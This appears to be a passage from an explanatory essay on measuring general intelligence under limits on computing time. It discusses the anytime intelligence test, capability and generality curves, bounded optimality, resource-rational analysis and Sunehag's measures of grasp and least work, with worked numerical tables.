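| 90% | 10 units |
| 99% | 100 units |
| 99.9% | 632 units |
| 100% | 1,000 units |

The generations in every row are equally inventive, but those in some rows end up knowing hundreds of times as much as those in others. Slightly better memory, more patient teaching or writing things down could move a species from one row to the next. Paper is more useful for keeping knowledge in this way than for running AIXItl. The model is far too simple to be a history of our species, but it shows how a gradual change in minds could produce the sudden change in achievement that Wei Dai describes.

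In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) deny that any test could draw a sharp line between minds that have general intelligence and minds that don't. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They can't mean simulation universality, which has an exact definition and is not arbitrary. But they seem to be right about general intelligence in the everyday sense. The gap between people and chimpanzees can still be enormous, just as young children differ greatly from adults even though there is no exact age at which a child becomes an adult.

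The table does contain one exact threshold, at 100%. If a society passes on all its knowledge, the total grows forever, while at any lower share it eventually levels off. At 99.9%, the limit is 1,000 units. This is a difference of kind, much like the one Ruthenis and Deutsch have in mind, but it takes a very long time to appear. After 100 generations, the society that passes on everything has 100 units and the one that passes on 99.9% has 95, and an observer who knew only those totals could easily attribute the difference to luck.

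## How can generality be measured when computing time counts?

The Legg–Hutter measure does not depend on how long an agent thinks. The obvious correction is to test agents under a time limit, but then someone has to decide how long each agent gets, and a limit that is ample for a laptop may be far too short for a person.

### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a test that assumes nothing about the speed or ability of whoever takes it. They wanted time to count because otherwise an exhaustive search would be rated as intelligent. But they didn't want the result to depend only on speed, because they thought that a dull mind probably can't solve many hard problems however long it has.

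The first environment is about as simple as possible and lasts one microsecond. Each later one lasts 50% longer than the one before. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the test uses only environments where random behaviour earns 0 on average, so a fast agent gains nothing on average by making many random actions. If the agent's average reward in an environment is R, the test multiplies the complexity level by 1 + R/2 for the next one, so an average of 0.4 raises the level by 20% and −0.4 lowers it by 20%. The score is the average over all the environments so far, so the examiner can stop at any moment and still have a result.

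Some arithmetic shows how this treats slow agents. Suppose a person needs a second to act and averages 0.6 whenever there is time to act at all. A machine acts almost instantly but averages only 0.3. (In a real test the averages would change as the environments became harder.)

| Length of test | Environments | Too short for the person | Person's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0.30 |
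| 9 minutes | 48 | 35 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 7 weeks | 70 | 35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 year | 75 | 35 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The person's 35 zeros matter less as the test gets longer, and the person's score approaches 0.6. The agent that leads after nine minutes is therefore behind after a year.

Timing a test also lets an agent cheat by guessing until luck gives it a positive average and then doing nothing for the rest of the time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe address this by discarding an idle agent's most recent rewards. If an agent takes ten actions in the first 30 seconds and then stops, only the first five count at the end of a minute, and none count at the end of an hour.

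They also describe a version of the test that counts actions instead of microseconds. An agent and a copy of it that thinks ten times as slowly should get the same score on this version, but the copy should score lower on the timed one. Giving an agent both tests would therefore show how much of its timed score is due to speed.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gave only illustrative results. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version of their test on people and on Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. Both had to move around a small set of cells, staying close to an object that brought rewards and away from one that brought penalties. People and Q-learning did about equally well. Hardly anybody would conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person, so the result is mainly evidence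 about the test. Its small, randomly generated worlds contain no language and little that resembles ordinary life, so people may have had few chances to use their strengths.

### Capability and generality

A single score can't distinguish an agent that is decent at everything from one that is brilliant at half the tasks and useless at the rest. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, separates the two by first sorting tasks by difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. *Capability* is the area under this curve:

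Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

*Spread* measures how far the curve is from a clean step, where the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

*Generality* is 1/S. A rescaled version runs from −1 to 1, which makes it easier to compare tests with different difficulty scales. Here are three invented agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Rescaled |
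|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Solves nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

All three have the same capability. The first is completely general in this sense, although it can't do anything hard. Generality doesn't have to fall as capability rises. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, an agent's curve moves four units towards harder tasks without changing shape, so its capability rises from 10.5 to 14.5 while its generality stays at 3.98.

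By 2021 researchers had applied these measures to people, monkeys, rats and machines. In one experiment, 496 people tried to collect as many dots as possible in 23 mazes. Their rescaled generality averaged 0.31, and about 13% of them had a negative score, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes. The correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03.

Another experiment used 35 puzzles about series of letters. The 48 participants had an average generality of 0.45, and the more capable ones tended to be more general (a correlation of 0.36). Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most participants. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed on easy series of other kinds.

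People also had higher generality than macaques and six neural networks at recognising distorted pictures. But on tasks like those in the 2011 trial, the machines were more general than the people. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells had low generality, because their success depended much less on the number of smells than the experimenters had assumed.

Computing time affects this metric mostly through the definition of difficulty. For the letter series, difficulty was Levin's Kt, which is roughly the length of the rule in bits plus the logarithm of the time needed to run it. The speed prior makes the same trade-off between length and time. Other tests defined difficulty differently, and the choice of definition can change the result. Among 419 programs that classified iris flowers, the most general was a kind of decision tree under one definition and a support vector machine under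 another.

The metric also doesn't specify how long the agent may take over each task. A clerk given a day per puzzle has a different curve from the same clerk given a minute, and so may have a different generality. One still has to choose the time limit before drawing the curve.

### The best program for a given machine

A different approach starts with the machine and looks for the best program it could run. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave a precise definition of this idea, which they call *bounded optimality*:

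p* = argmax_p V(p, M, E)

Here M is the machine, p is any program that M can run, and V is the average value of the outcomes when M runs p in a set of environments E. The environments keep changing while the program computes, so V already accounts for any value lost by acting late.

Turing's rule for perfect chess would eventually find the right move, but the player would run out of time long before then. Russell and Subramanian call this kind of rationality "calculative" and regard it as having little practical value. By contrast, a computer with eight megabytes of memory has a best chess program for tournament conditions, because there are only finitely many programs to compare. There are 2^(2^26) candidates, a number with about 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian have not identified the best one.

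They do find the best programs for a much simpler machine, one that sorts mail. Suppose it has three ways to read a postcode:

| Method | Time | Expected reward if it finishes | Expected reward with a random deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 |

If the next letter always arrives after eight seconds, the slow method is best. If it arrives at a random moment in the next ten seconds, the slow method finishes only 30% of the time, and the medium one is better. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, when letters arrived at the ideal rate, running the best sequence of networks gave about 7% better results than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

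The designer may not know the deadline in advance. The machine can then run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, keeping the best answer so far. For any deadline T, the first program in this sequence designed for at least T has a deadline of less than 2T, and all the programs up to and including it take less than 4T together. On a machine four times as fast, the sequence therefore produces by time T an answer at least as good as that of any program designed for T.

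This result is about a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as every other program does on the original machine. The constant k plays the same role as the slowdown factor c in bounded-time universality. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous".

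AIXItl's factor of 2^l is enormous for any interesting l because AIXItl has to try all the programs itself. The factor of four is much smaller because it covers only the extra computation needed when the deadline is unknown, and it applies only once somebody has supplied a good program for each possible deadline. AIXItl's guarantee is also about provable claims, whereas bounded optimality is about results.

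But a bounded-optimal agent can be extremely narrow. The mail sorter makes the best possible use of its machine and can only sort mail. Bounded optimality is therefore a standard of generality only if E contains a wide range of environments, and the definition leaves the choice of E and its probabilities to the designer.

### Resource-rational analysis of people

Psychologists apply the same idea to the human mind in *resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths did much to develop. Researchers first describe the problem a person is solving, then assume a set of basic mental operations and how much time or effort each one takes. From these they work out the best strategy a mind with those limits could use, and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, they revise the assumptions and try again.

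Suppose a person is choosing between two options, and each glance at the evidence takes one second and points to the better option 70% of the time. If they take three glances and follow the majority, they are right about 78% of the time, and with five glances they are right about 84% of the time. If carrying out each choice takes one second, one glance gives 21 good choices a minute and five glances give about eight. If carrying out each choice takes a minute, one glance gives about 41 good choices an hour and five give about 46. Somebody who always takes one glance will look careless in a laboratory test scored only on mistakes, but may do very well in daily life.

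A researcher who can choose the penalties for computation after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look optimal. The method is more convincing when the penalties come from a separate experiment, or when the same penalties explain several kinds of behaviour. Even then, it measures how well people use the minds they have. A crow might use its mind just as well without being as general as a person.

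### Least work and grasp

Sunehag provides a way to compare agents without first choosing a single time limit. The basic quantity is *least work*, the smallest amount of computing with which a system can reach a given level of performance on a given task. The system may receive a hint, and the hint can be at most λ bits long. In simplified notation,

w_q(λ) = the least work with which any hint of at most λ bits leads to performance q

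*Grasp* presents the same information in reverse, keeping λ fixed and listing the levels of performance the system can reach with each budget of work. A chess expert may see at once what a novice finds only after long calculation, so the expert has a better grasp of the position. Sunehag says the novice can sometimes succeed through *grind*.

The limit on hints matters because information can replace computation. Suppose a system has to find a secret 20-bit string and has a program that checks whether a guess is right. It tries all the strings in numerical order, and the secret string is 20 ones, so it comes last. If a hint gives the first few bits, the system has to try only the strings that begin with them.

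| Hint | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 |
| First 5 bits | 32,768 |
| First 10 bits | 1,024 |
| First 15 bits | 32 |
| All 20 bits | 1 |

Each extra bit of the hint halves the work. We can also fix the budget and calculate how long a hint the system needs. With a budget of 1,024 tests it needs 10 bits, and with 1,000 it needs 11. Sunehag calls this length the *work-bounded complexity* of the task. Because it depends on the budget, the same task can seem simple to somebody with a lot of time and complicated to somebody in a hurry.

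The numbers in the table apply only to this search procedure. A system that tried the strings in reverse order would find 20 ones on its first attempt. A high count therefore shows only that this system has a poor grasp of the problem, not that the problem itself is hard. Comparing two systems would also be unfair if only one had a hint.

If a system answers differently each time, one can set its computing budget by how reliable it needs to be. In Sunehag's example, one model succeeds in 10% of attempts and another in 40%. If attempts are independent and one can recognise a correct answer, the first model needs 22 attempts to have at least a 90% chance of success, and the second needs five. A test of what the models can do eventually would miss this difference, because both can produce the right answer.

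A system can improve its grasp by keeping something useful from earlier work. Suppose each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, and at every step a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if they are the same. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulating the whole process takes 524,800 updates. But 1,024 is a power of two, and after any such number of steps most of the intermediate effects cancel out. The cell is 1 if its original value differs from that of the cell 1,024 places to its right, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows this only has to find the second cell and compare the two. The shortcut can be written in one line, but finding it and proving that it works take separate work.

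Sunehag describes *work-bounded agents*, which must divide a limited amount of work between the present task and preparation for later ones. Reading observations, updating beliefs and deciding what to think about all use up some of that work. Suppose that building an index would take 1,000 units of work, save 30 units on every later task, and need 10 units of upkeep per task. The agent would save a net 20 units per task, so it would recover the work of building the index after 50 tasks. If it will do only 30 tasks, it should search without the index. And if it needs the index less and less often, the upkeep will eventually take more work than the index saves.

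AIXI does not face this decision because its computing time is unlimited. Sunehag compares AIXItl's limits to the limits on hints and work in the definition of grasp. But AIXItl is nearly all what Sunehag calls "grind", because it reruns all its candidates in every cycle and the search among them never gets faster.

A comparison of grasp can favour a system when much of the computation behind its ability was done earlier. Sunehag mentions a neural network that plays strong chess without searching, because its training used the results of another program's searches. Each move takes little computation because so much went into the training. He treats the computation needed to reach such a state as a separate quantity, *acquisition depth*. Which measure matters depends on whether one wants to know how good a system is now or how efficiently it became good.

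### When performance curves cross

One system's grasp *dominates* another's if the first system can reach every level the second can, with no more work than the second needs. Often neither system's grasp dominates the other's. The table shows three invented agents' scores on the same test, all without hints.

| Agent | Score with 1,000 steps | Score with 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60 | 70 |
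| Thorough | 10 | 95 |
| Strong | 75 | 97 |

If Strong is also ahead at every other budget, it dominates both others. Neither Quick nor Thorough dominates the other, because their curves cross. Quick needs less work to reach a score of 60, but Thorough needs less to reach 90, which Quick may never reach.

Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a *partial order* because it leaves some pairs unranked. Quick and Thorough are unranked rather than equal, since each is far better than the other at some budget. Which is better overall depends on how much weight someone gives each budget. If only these two budgets count, Quick has the higher weighted average whenever the short one gets more than a third of the weight. An emergency doctor might give the short budget nearly all the weight, while a historian might give it hardly any.

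The anytime test contains such a decision. Each environment counts equally and lasts 50% longer than the one before, so the step from 1 to 1.5 microseconds affects the score as much as the step from 1 to 1.5 days. This weighting is reasonable if one knows nothing about the agent's natural speed.

Adding tasks makes crossings more likely, since one agent dominates another only if it is at least as good on every task at every budget. The Legg–Hutter measure handles multiple tasks by weighting each environment, but it ignores budgets. Generality is therefore a single spectrum only after one has weighted both tasks and budgets. Without those weights, one agent can still be more general than another, but some pairs of agents can't be ranked.

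### Can minds be ranked on one line?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any such weighting would be arbitrary. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence in terms of achieving many goals in many environments. But there are vast numbers of goals and environments, and there is no natural way to divide them into types or decide how much each type should count. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different figure.

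Chilson and Schwitzgebel say people tend to overlook this because we choose the tasks that we are good at. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we would die almost immediately in most of the universe. A dolphin that judged us by our performance in the sea would rate us poorly. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", better than people at some things and worse at others, sometimes within the same field. An absurd mistake is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, much as our falling for optical illusions is weak evidence that we lack it. A high score on an IQ test is equally weak evidence that a system has general intelligence.

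A natural reply to the argument about arbitrary weights is that people who do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others, as the correlations behind the g factor show. If everyone who scored higher on one test also scored higher on all the others, every weighting would rank people in the same order, so the choice of weights wouldn't matter. Real correlations are much weaker, but they are strong enough to make a single number a useful, if rough, summary of a person's results on such tests.

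Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that the skills measured by IQ tests may go with broader abilities in people, but they point out that this would be a fact about one species. A pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic is no evidence of its vocabulary. Even among people, the pattern can be weak if the tasks are narrow. In the maze experiment, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in the results. A correlation also describes a group rather than an individual. Adding a thousand copies of a chess program to a group of people taking a set of tests would change the correlations without making anyone in the group more or less able.

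Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about exact scores, but rough comparisons can hold even when people disagree a lot about the weights. They accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A person who can cook, argue, read a map and learn a new card game scores higher than a chess program under any weighting that doesn't give chess nearly all the weight. But a modest change in the weights is enough to reverse the order of Quick and Thorough.
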